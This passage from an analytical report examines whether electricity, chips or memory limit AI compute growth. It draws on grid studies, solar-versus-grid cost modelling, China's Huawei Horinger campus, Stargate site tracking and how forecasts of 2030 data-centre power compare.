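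Epoch and McGeady and colleagues seem to disagree most directly about spare capacity. McGeady and colleagues say that the country has effectively none, and Epoch says that it usually has plenty. Both can be right, because McGeady and colleagues are describing the peak hours and Epoch the rest of the year. Whether power is the binding constraint therefore depends on data centres agreeing to reduce their load at the peak, and on grid operators connecting them sooner in return. CSIS now supports this approach too. Its *Power Access for AI* says that planners slow down connections by assuming that every large user will draw full power at the same time.

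Wu and colleagues simulated three data centres on a standard model grid to test whether flexible workloads would let it support more data-centre capacity. Without this flexibility, the grid could support 4.6 GW. Delaying jobs that could wait raised this by 21%, and moving requests between sites raised it by 5%. Doing both raised it by 34%, to 6.2 GW, with no new power lines. This is a large gain for a change in scheduling, but well short of the several doublings that AI developers want by 2030.

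There are also doubts about how well flexibility would work in practice. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that the US energy department's advisory board thinks some inference can move between regions, but that flexible demand doesn't remove the need for firm power. Epoch itself says nobody knows how well flexible demand would work at close to 100 GW. Data-centre companies objected when PJM proposed compulsory cuts during emergencies if too few of them volunteered. Google, however, has already agreed to flexible arrangements in Indiana and Tennessee.

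The power sources Epoch AI counts add up to more than 100 GW, so a hard national limit before 2030 looks unlikely. Epoch's claim that delays will last only months is less certain, because several of the fastest options depend on equipment that is in short supply. The claim also depends on AI companies continuing to spend. In June 2026, Epoch found that capital spending by five of the largest companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Two months later, in a study of Anthropic, it judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

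### What a faster connection is worth

A November 2026 study by Newkirk and colleagues estimates the cost of waiting for power. They modelled AI training sites across the continental United States and compared four ways of powering them: a grid connection, off-grid gas with diesel backup, and two kinds of off-grid solar with batteries. One solar design converts the panels' direct current (DC) to the alternating current (AC) used on the grid, while the other uses DC throughout.

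For each location, they simulated the site's electricity needs hour by hour, including cooling, and searched for the cheapest design that could meet them in full at least 99% of the time. They then added the value of the computing that the owner gives up while waiting for power:

speed-adjusted cost = (capital + operating costs + value of idle GPU-hours) ÷ electricity delivered

All the amounts are discounted to present value. An idle GPU-hour counts as $2.40, the market price for renting an H100.

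Grid power usually costs less per kilowatt-hour than solar with batteries. In the Permian Basin of West Texas, DC solar costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour and AC solar 33 cents, while grid power in Houston costs 5.5 cents. The cost of solar depends mainly on the longest cloudy spell, because the batteries have to last through it. Sites in Colorado and northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, but solar power costs 21 cents at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California site, which is foggier.

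When Newkirk and colleagues include the cost of idle GPUs, DC solar is cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in 15%. They assume that solar takes two years to build, a grid connection takes two and a half to five years depending on the region, and gas takes four years. If gas takes three years, solar is cheapest in about 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

Each month of delay costs a site with 100,000 GPUs about $175 million of computing. In the Permian example, DC solar costs 6.2 cents per kilowatt-hour less than AC solar, which saves $570 million over the life of the project, or about $92 million for each cent. Opening a month earlier therefore justifies paying almost 2 cents more per kilowatt-hour for the life of the site. Opening a year earlier justifies paying about 23 cents more, slightly more than the gap between Permian solar and Houston grid power.

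These percentages are shares of locations, and developers don't choose sites evenly across the country, so the results don't mean that 85% of new data centres should run on solar. The two-year build time for solar comes from an earlier study and industry experts, and nobody has yet tested it on a gigawatt site.

A deeper problem is that the calculation assumes the chips are already waiting for power. If a company can't get chips until its grid connection is ready, it loses nothing by waiting for the cheaper power, and the ordinary cost comparison applies. In a middle case, the company can get chips but can postpone buying them. If each GPU and its share of the server cost $40,000, postponing saves about $1.10 per GPU-hour, which reduces the net loss from $2.40 to $1.30. Newkirk and colleagues find that in the median location, solar beats the grid only if a GPU-hour is worth more than $1.61.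 At $1.30, the grid would be the better choice in more than half of locations.

The study shows how much a company should pay for speed if power is its binding constraint, but it can't show that power is the constraint.

### Chips, then power, then memory

The scarcest input has changed several times since 2023. In 2023 and 2024 it was mostly chips, because TSMC couldn't package enough of them. A data center developer with a spare gigawatt of power would have struggled to get enough chips to use it.

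Complaints about power became more common as TSMC expanded. Works in Progress quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg saying that his company would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy, and OpenAI's Sam Altman telling Congress that the abundance of AI will be limited by the abundance of energy. The article appeared in June 2026, but Zuckerberg's remark is from 2024 and Altman's is from May 2025, so neither is evidence about conditions in 2026. McGeady and colleagues' paper and Nadella's remark about idle chips are also from 2025.

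Even then, the shortage of power was uneven. CoreWeave's delay between receiving hardware and earning money from it shrank during 2025, whereas a shortage of sites would have lengthened it. Tracking this delay across the industry would be one of the best ways to tell which input is scarce, but few companies report it.

In 2026, memory became scarce. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Memory prices rose faster than Nvidia had expected, and growth in TSMC's packaging capacity was slowing too. Nvidia signed large multiyear contracts for supplies, which it would have had little reason to do if its customers were running out of places to put chips.

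But Nvidia is also spending money to secure sites, through the Portsmouth deal and its guarantees to neoclouds. It wouldn't need to do this if its customers had plenty of powered buildings. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has said that data-centre builders "can't get enough power", according to Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook*.

These signs are easier to reconcile because they concern different years. Today's memory shortage limits how many chips Nvidia can deliver in the next year or so. A turbine ordered in late 2026 with a wait of four to seven years would arrive between 2030 and 2033. Memory could therefore limit how much computing developers add in 2027, and power could limit how much they add at the end of the decade.

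The limits set by chip supply and power may also be close together. Suppose factories can make enough chips in a year to use 16 GW, and developers can bring 15 GW of power online. Power is the binding constraint, but adding 5 GW of power would allow only 1 GW more of chips to run. In that case, a cloud company that reports a power shortage and a chipmaker that reports a memory shortage can both be right, and fixing either shortage alone would help very little.

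The most likely situation in the United States in late 2026 is that a shortage of powered sites limits some companies, while the supply of chips and memory limits total growth in AI compute. The evidence is indirect because nobody publishes a count of idle chips, and a large count would be the clearest sign that power was limiting the total.

### China: plenty of power, too few chips

China is a useful test because it has ample power but is short of chips. An analyst quoted in the Delaware Valley Journal says that China connected 429 GW of new generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States. Wind and solar made up 83% of this, so the effective capacity was much smaller, but coal and gas alone came to 54 GW. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares each layer of the AI industry and rates China ahead in energy and the G7 countries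 and their partners dominant in semiconductors.

If power were the main limit on AI computing, China should have the largest data centres, but Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is far smaller than Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (November 2026), the campus has 170 MW of IT power and computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 7% of Colossus 2's.

Epoch worked mainly from satellite images. It counted and measured the cooling equipment to estimate how much heat the buildings could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use. It judged whether a building was running from signs such as spinning fans, water vapour and parked cars. The first building was running by June 2025, the second by May 2026 and the third by August 2026. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch estimated the types of chip from Huawei's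 sales, arriving at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Epoch checked its power estimate against the capacity of the site's substation, which can supply 304 MW, and its backup generators, which can supply 230 MW.

The table compares Horinger with Colossus 2 and a second campus in Inner Mongolia whose chips may belong to ByteDance. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes this second campus.

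| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| VNET Ulanqab, October 2026 | 221 MW | 123,000 | 557 |
| Huawei Horinger, August 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |
| VNET Ulanqab, projected for late 2027 | 700 MW | 388,000 | 554 |
| Huawei Horinger, projected for early 2028 | 351 MW | 141,000 | 402 |

Colossus 2 has almost 14 times Horinger's computing power because it has 5.6 times the IT power and gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt. Chinese developers can make up for their lower efficiency by using more electricity, as Huawei's CloudMatrix system does. According to SemiAnalysis, each of its chips is only a third as fast as a Blackwell, but it has five times as many, which more than makes up for the difference. However, this approach requires many chips, which China is short of.

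Some of Horinger's existing capacity may be unused. Xataka reports that four of its buildings, three of them in operation, could cool 286 MW of computers. Epoch projects only 216 MW for the same four buildings, because local figures suggest that about 76% of the racks in the surrounding district are in use. If that rate holds for Huawei's own buildings, more chips could run there immediately, and another gigawatt of power would not increase the amount of computing.

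Horinger's computing power per megawatt is projected to fall by 2028, even though the site is getting newer chips. Its next building is due to use Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which Epoch's figures imply needs about 1.8 kW of IT power but has only half the H100's peak 8-bit speed. Comparing 8-bit speeds may undervalue the chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, it runs twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, and it has more memory than the H200.

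Other Chinese projects are also waiting for chips. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia that it eventually wants to expand to the gigawatt scale. At 1.8 kW each, 160,000 chips would use less than 300 MW, and the schedule depends on how fast Huawei can make them. In August, the energy company Envision finished a building that can hold up to a million accelerators, according to China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Filling it with Huawei chips would take about three-quarters of the chips Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025, by Epoch's count.

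Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company didn't have enough capacity to meet demand even within China. The scarcest component is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. By then, Huawei's slower chips will also be a growing constraint. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

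Chinese companies also rent compute abroad, which would make little sense if electricity were their main problem. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate by IFP that China has access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s. About 1 million of these are in foreign clouds, and IFP expects that number to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Even if all 4.6 million were in China and ran as inefficiently as Horinger, they would need only about 10 GW of IT power.

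CFR, a US think tank, estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026, under a proposed change in US export policy, would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The chips would increase China's computing power by about 65% but would need 5 to 6 GW of facility power, a small fraction of what the country adds in a year.

China could also supply enough electricity to match Colossus 2 with its own chips. At Horinger's efficiency, a site matching Colossus 2's June 2026 computing power would need about 2.3 GW of IT power. It would also need about 1.55 million Huawei chips, more than the 1.3 million that Epoch counts for 2024 and 2025 combined.

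## Forecasting in gigawatts or in growth rates

Forecasters can express future AI computing as a total, such as 200 GW of data centres in 2030, or as a growth rate, such as a 2.5-fold increase in computing power every year. They can convert one into the other by assuming how fast compute per watt will improve, but different mistakes are easy to overlook in each.

There are four arguments for forecasting in gigawatts. Forecasters can compare a total with known quantities, such as a country's generating capacity. Projects already under construction determine much of the total a year or two ahead. Outsiders can check the total using permits and satellite images. The unit also means the same thing whatever chips are in use. The arguments for growth rates are that they capture efficiency gains, require no model of sites and supply chains, and have often continued for longer than analysts expected.

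### Comparing a forecast with known totals

Growth of 2.3× a year, the rate at which the record for IT power at a single site has risen since mid-2024, is easier to judge when converted to gigawatts. The AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 needed about 30 GW. If that total grew 2.3× a year, it would reach 69 GW by the end of 2026 and about 1,900 GW by the end of 2030, which is more than the entire generating capacity of the United States today, about 1,300 GW.

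Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If the same share applied to power, the US part of the total would be about 1,400 GW, more than all the country's power plants can generate. The sites added in 2030 alone would cost $38–65 trillion at $35–60 billion per gigawatt.

So total power can't keep growing at this rate until 2030. The comparison doesn't show when growth will slow, and 1,300 GW isn't the true limit, because the country can build more plants but other users already need most of the existing ones at peak times. According to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, RAND made the same kind of comparison for a nearer date. It compared its figure of 68 GW for AI in 2027 with California's total power capacity of 86 GW in 2022.

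Adding a fixed amount of power each year gives a very different forecast from applying a fixed growth rate. In the table below, one column applies 2.3× a year and the others assume developers add 20 GW every year. The chips installed in 2026 provide 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt of facility power, about the GB200's figure with a peak PUE of 1.2, and each later year's chips provide 40% more.

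| End of | Power at 2.3× a year | Power with 20 GW added a year | Its growth | H100-equivalents with 20 GW added a year | Their growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 GW | 30 GW | – | 20 million | – |
| 2026 | 69 GW | 50 GW | 67% | 40 million | 100% |
| 2027 | 159 GW | 70 GW | 40% | 68 million | 70% |
| 2028 | 365 GW | 90 GW | 29% | 107 million | 58% |
| 2029 | 840 GW | 110 GW | 22% | 162 million | 51% |
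| 2030 | 1,930 GW | 130 GW | 18% | 239 million | 47% |

If developers keep adding the same amount of power capacity, its growth rate still drops from 67% to 18%. A falling growth rate is therefore not evidence that power, or anything else, has run out.

The table also shows why a forecaster of AI progress might prefer to work in computing power, which grows 12× in five years while electrical power grows 4.3×. The 20 GW figure is illustrative and low, since chipmakers sold about 22 GW of chips, measured in IT power, in the year to October 2026.

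### Two growth rates from the same data

In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3× a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7× to 4.1×), doubling every seven months (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). In October, it reported that new capacity had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The first figure is for total capacity and the second is for new capacity over a shorter period, so the difference between them does not by itself show that growth slowed sharply during 2026.

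The difference between January's headline, about the stock of computing power, and October's, about the quarterly flow of new capacity, explains little of the gap. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, says Epoch fitted the January trend to the computing power sold each quarter, which is also a flow. When sales grow steadily for several years, the total ends up growing at nearly the same rate.

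Most of the gap between the two rates comes from their different starting dates. Epoch estimates that sales grew roughly 6× in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first sold in large numbers. One year at 6× followed by two years at 2.5× multiplies sales by 37.5, an average of 3.3× a year. The two rates are therefore consistent, and the main slowdown came around the start of 2024.

The quarterly figures Epoch published in January support this. Sales rose 5.9×, from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later, though the first figure leaves out some of Google's chips. From the third quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2024, sales by Nvidia and Google grew 2.6×. Including Amazon, AMD and Huawei raises that to 3.5×, but only because their figures start in 2024. Unless Epoch corrected for this, the wider coverage also raised the January rate.

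October's 2.5× falls outside January's 90% interval. The interval appears to cover uncertainty about the trend from 2022 to 2025, so it shouldn't be read as a range for future growth. Over five years, computing power grows 391× at 3.3× a year and 98× at 2.5× a year. If compute per watt improves 40% a year, the 30 GW of 2025 becomes about 2,200 GW in 2030 at the higher rate and 550 GW at the lower one.

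Epoch AI has published several other growth rates that are easy to confuse with these. For example, it found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3× a year since 2019, which happens to be the same rate as the record for power at a single site.

| What grew | Measured since | Growth per year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of all Nvidia chips | 2019 | 2.3× | 64× |
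| AI computing power, January 2026 estimate | 2022 | 3.3× | 391× |
| AI computing power sold per quarter, October 2026 estimate | 2024 | 2.5× | 98× |
| Computing power of the largest site | August 2024 | 3.3× | 391× |
| IT power of the largest site | mid-2024 | 2.3× | 64× |
| Computation used to train frontier models, 2024 estimate | 2010 | 4–5× | 1,000–3,100× |

Epoch sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Its data ended before Nvidia recorded any revenue from Rubin, which then brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026. The computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments also doubled in a single quarter. Epoch's next estimate of sales growth could well be higher.

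Measured growth in computing power also depends on whether the forecaster counts chips' speed with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed. For earlier Nvidia chips, 16-bit speed gave the same count, because they all ran twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, puts the ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit speed at 4.4 for Rubin. By the figures in his *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a Rubin GPU counts as almost 9 H100s at 8 bits but 4 at 16 bits.

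A gigawatt of Rubins would then provide about 2.6 million H100-equivalents by the 8-bit count but about 1.2 million by the 16-bit count, which is no more than a gigawatt of GB200s provides. The choice of count will heavily affect the growth rate for 2027 but not the number of gigawatts.

### Ceilings that didn't hold

In 2022, Epoch AI found that training computation had grown about 4× a year since 2010. The trend continued, and in 2024 Epoch's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended 4–5× a year as the baseline for growth, before any adjustment for bottlenecks. A forecaster could have predicted this growth by extending the 2010–2022 trend, without knowing anything about turbines or chip packaging.

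Forecasters who looked at the physical limits often set them too low. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave a 33% chance that growth in the number of GPUs used for the largest training runs would slow significantly right after GPT-5. It argued that large data centres used around 100 MW and a nuclear plant generated only 1 GW, so developers would struggle to power sites many times larger. A later note on the post said the claim was probably wrong because developers could split training among several sites.

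Developers don't publish enough about recent runs to settle the claim itself. But the post was wrong about power, since Colossus 2 passed 1 GW of facility power on one campus in 2026. Epoch's 2024 forecast of US AI capacity and London Economics' estimate of chip supply were also much too low. In each case the analysts started from an existing supply forecast and underestimated how much buyers would pay to expand supply.

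Despite this record, forecasts based on growth rates can still be far off. Quarterly chip sales rose about sixfold in the two years after 2023, while a forecaster who extrapolated 2023's growth of 6× would have expected a 36-fold rise.

### Watching the sites

Developers start building a data centre long before it opens, so a forecaster who watches construction sites can predict the next year or two better than a trend line can. Epoch AI found that the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Colossus 2 reached 1 GW two to four months later than Epoch had forecast in November 2025. Epoch expected Stargate Abilene to reach 1 GW in July 2026, and it did so by November, at most about four months late.

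Epoch also forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The latest edition of Epoch's database lists 1,246 MW of IT power for the site, or about 1.46 million H100-equivalents at the efficiency of the site's June equipment.

Site data are most useful when growth is about to depart from its trend. If the computing power of the largest data center grew 3.3× a year from Colossus 2's level in June 2026, it would reach about 7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Epoch projects about half as much from the sites under construction, with 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion.

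### What Stargate shows about announcements

OpenAI runs Stargate, a $500 billion programme, with the cloud company Oracle and SoftBank. In September 2025 the partners announced five more US sites. Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate* put the planned total at nearly 7 GW, towards a goal of 10 GW. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), seven sites were under development and were due to exceed 9 GW in total by 2029.

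In the first version of its report, dated April 17, Epoch AI said 0.6 GW was already running at Abilene. Six days later, it cut the figure to 0.3 GW because a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW of IT power was in operation. It also moved the site's expected completion from the third quarter of 2026 to the fourth. Satellite images can show roofs and cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are running. In the corrected report, Epoch still describes four of Abilene's eight buildings as operational, which fits 0.6 GW better than 0.3 GW.

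By November 2026, Abilene had 824 MW of IT power, which corresponds to nearly all of the 1.2 GW planned there. If no other Stargate site has opened, about an eighth of the programme's planned capacity is now running, up from 3% in April. The most advanced of the other sites were due to receive their first buildings only around the end of the year, and a developer can hand over a building well before the computers in it run.

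The partners' own dates were less reliable than Epoch's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US* reported that the two SoftBank sites would offer 1.5 GW within 18 months, by about March 2027. Epoch expects 1.2 GW of that, in Milam County, Texas, at the end of 2028. It gives no date for the rest, in Lordstown, Ohio, which has since banned future data centres.

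Plans can also move from one company to another. OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft has since partnered with the developer on a 900 MW site next door. A forecast of OpenAI's capacity should subtract the expansion, but a forecast of the world total should count the 900 MW site.

The announced figures also mix IT power and facility power. The developer of the Shackelford County site in Texas gives its size as 1.4 GW of IT power. Epoch converts this to about 2 GW of facility power because the site will use closed-loop cooling in a hot climate. Adding 1.4 GW to other companies' facility figures would understate the total.

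The sites' power capacity is far more certain than their computing power. Epoch's figures for the individual sites add up to about 18 million H100-equivalents. Abilene's Blackwells provide about 830 H100-equivalents per megawatt of facility power, but Epoch assumes about 2,100 at the later sites, based on the trend in energy efficiency. If every site were only as efficient as Abilene, the same power capacity would provide 8 million H100-equivalents.

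### How much of the world the site data cover

By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 44% of the world's AI computing power, across 86 sites, up from about 15% in November 2025. That is enough to catch a large error in an estimate based on chip sales, but the database still omits more than half of the total.

The database's total is also a poor measure of growth, because the increase in coverage from 15% to 44% would have nearly tripled it even if nobody had installed any new chips. The sites that Epoch tracked first were among the largest, and large new campuses may grow faster than the ordinary data centres that hold much of the rest.

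Forecasts based on scheduled capacity also need to allow for delays. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) projects that only 50–60% of the US data-centre capacity scheduled for the next one to two years will open on time. A forecaster who assumed that all of it would open on time would overestimate the additions by 67–100%.

For 2030, a count of today's construction sites is closer to a minimum than a forecast. A site that takes one year to reach 1 GW could start construction in 2029 and be running by 2030, but today's count would miss it. Beyond about two years, a forecaster has to assume how fast construction will grow.

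### Why forecasts for 2030 differ

Published totals for 2030 range from 74 GW to about 700 GW, but many measure different things. Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power* (2025) says computing could require 200 GW worldwide and 100 GW in the United States. The table lists these figures with others for the same year.

| Forecast for 2030 | GW | Place | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
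| Berkeley Lab | 74 | United States | average draw of all data centres |
| Berkeley Lab | 124–148 | United States | grid connections of all data centres |
| Bain | 100 | United States | computing demand |
| Epoch AI | over 100 | world | AI capacity |
| IFP | over 130 | world | growth in AI demand, not the total |
| Projection reported by Mujtaba | 174 | world | all computing |
| Bain | 200 | world | computing demand |
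| RAND | 327 | world | AI data centres |
| AMD's Morales | about 700 | world | total demand, kind of power not stated |

Forecasts of the same future can differ by a factor of four because of scope alone. Berkeley Lab's average draw of 74 GW for US data centres corresponds to 148 GW of grid connections if data centres use half of their connected capacity. If the United States has half of the world's demand, as in Bain's forecast, the world figure is about 300 GW. If AI servers account for about half of that, AI needs about 150 GW.

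The last step uses a forecast by the research firm Gartner, which expects AI servers to use close to half of data-centre electricity by 2030. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*, Gartner estimates that AI servers used 95 million MWh in 2025 and will use 175 million in 2026 and 258 million in 2027. Those amounts of energy equal average power draws of 11 GW, 20 GW and 29 GW.

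These averages are far below Epoch's 30 GW for 2025 because they cover only the servers. Adding Epoch's allowances for networking, cooling and idle capacity raises the 11 GW average to 18 to 29 GW of facility power. The average for 2027 rises to 50 to 78 GW, a range that includes RAND's 68 GW for that year.

Some of the disagreement among forecasts for 2030 is real. RAND's 327 GW for AI is more than twice the 150 GW derived from Berkeley Lab's forecast, because RAND extended the recent growth in chip supply. Bain's total also seems to come from a growth rate, since its chart, based on Epoch's data, shows demand for computing growing twice as fast as chip efficiency. Stating such a forecast in gigawatts makes it easier to check against the grid and budgets, but doesn't make the growth rate behind it more reliable.

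Even energy specialists revise their totals quickly. In December 2025 the research firm BloombergNEF forecast 106 GW of data-centre demand by 2035, apparently for the United States alone. That was 36% higher than the firm's forecast seven months earlier, according to MishTalk's *How Much Additional Power Will Data Centers Need by 2035*.

### Power in forecasts of AI timelines

People who forecast when AI will reach particular abilities mostly care about compute, and they use electricity in different ways to estimate it. *AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems surpass human researchers by the end of 2027. Its computing supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), calculates electrical power from the number of chips and doesn't use it as a limit.

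Dean expects the world's stock of AI computing power to grow about 2.25× a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. He attributes 1.35× a year to better chips and 1.65× to higher production. He thinks packaging and high-bandwidth memory will limit production through 2027. After that, he expects a shortage of wafers to slow production growth to about 1.25× a year.

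Multiplying the number of chips by the power each needs gives 15 GW for 2025, 29 GW for 2026 and 62 GW for 2027. About 50 GW of the 2027 total would be in the United States, or around 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. Comparing the 50 GW with the new capacity available to data centres would be a stricter test of whether that power could be supplied.

Dean's forecast of computing power has held up better than his forecast of electricity. He expected 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch counts about 20 million sold. He expected them to need 15 GW, but the chips sold needed about 30 GW, or 22 to 27 GW after allowing for installation. One reason for the gap is that he assumes 1,000 W of data-centre power per H100, while Epoch's figure is about 1,700 W. The chips sold by October 2026 already need nearly twice the 29 GW he expected for the end of that year.

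Nesov works in the opposite direction, starting with the gigawatts he expects a leading AI company to have and then estimating how much computation it can spend on pretraining, the first stage of training a large model. His totals exclude the chips that cloud providers use to offer that AI company's models to their own customers, which is why he gives a leading company 3–4 GW at the end of 2026, while other forecasts give 5–6 GW.

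| Model trained for | Company's total a year earlier | Power used for pretraining | Pretraining computation, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1–2 GW | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | 3–4 GW | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 17 GW | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | 28 GW | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| 2031 | 40 GW | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

For 2027, Nesov estimates that 1 GW of IT power can run 730,000 to 930,000 Blackwell processor dies. Running them for three months at 40% of their 8-bit peak gives about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Although the forecast is in gigawatts, it also depends on growth rates. For years without a clear source, he assumes IT power grows about 3× a year, and from 2028 he scales the company's total to SemiAnalysis's forecast for the world.

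Working in gigawatts lets Nesov match each year's capacity to the generation of chips likely to fill it. It also leads him to expect slower growth than the historical trend. He forecasts that pretraining compute will grow by a factor of about 170 in five years, or 2.8× a year, compared with 4–5× a year in Epoch's 2024 baseline.

Nesov stresses money more than any other limit. In a post in *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform*, written before Abilene fully opened, he estimated that the cost of a frontier training system was rising about 6× every two years and its computing power about 14×. At that rate, a system would cost $150 billion in 2028, which he called borderline plausible, and $900 billion in 2030. If spending stopped growing, computing power would grow only through improvements in computing power per dollar, about 2.2× every two years.

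*Slowdown After 2028* argues that without a transformative commercial success, funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029. Repeating this decade's growth in pretraining would then take until around 2050. The $150 billion looks less extreme now that Nvidia expects the five largest cloud companies to invest $1.3 trillion in 2027, but $900 billion for one training system would still be a large share of any plausible budget.

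Forecasting questions stated in gigawatts need especially careful wording. In May 2026, FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have* forecast around 2.2 GW of operational capacity at the end of 2027. It starts with the capacity at Abilene and concludes that few new sites can open in time, because they usually take 18 to 36 months to build.

But OpenAI had already reported about 1.9 GW for the end of 2025, most of it rented, and it expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Dean and Nesov both put the leading company at about 10 GW by the end of 2027. FutureSearch's estimate makes sense only if it leaves out most of the capacity OpenAI rents. A question about OpenAI's "total" capacity could therefore resolve near 2 GW or near 10 GW, depending on whether the judge counts rented capacity.
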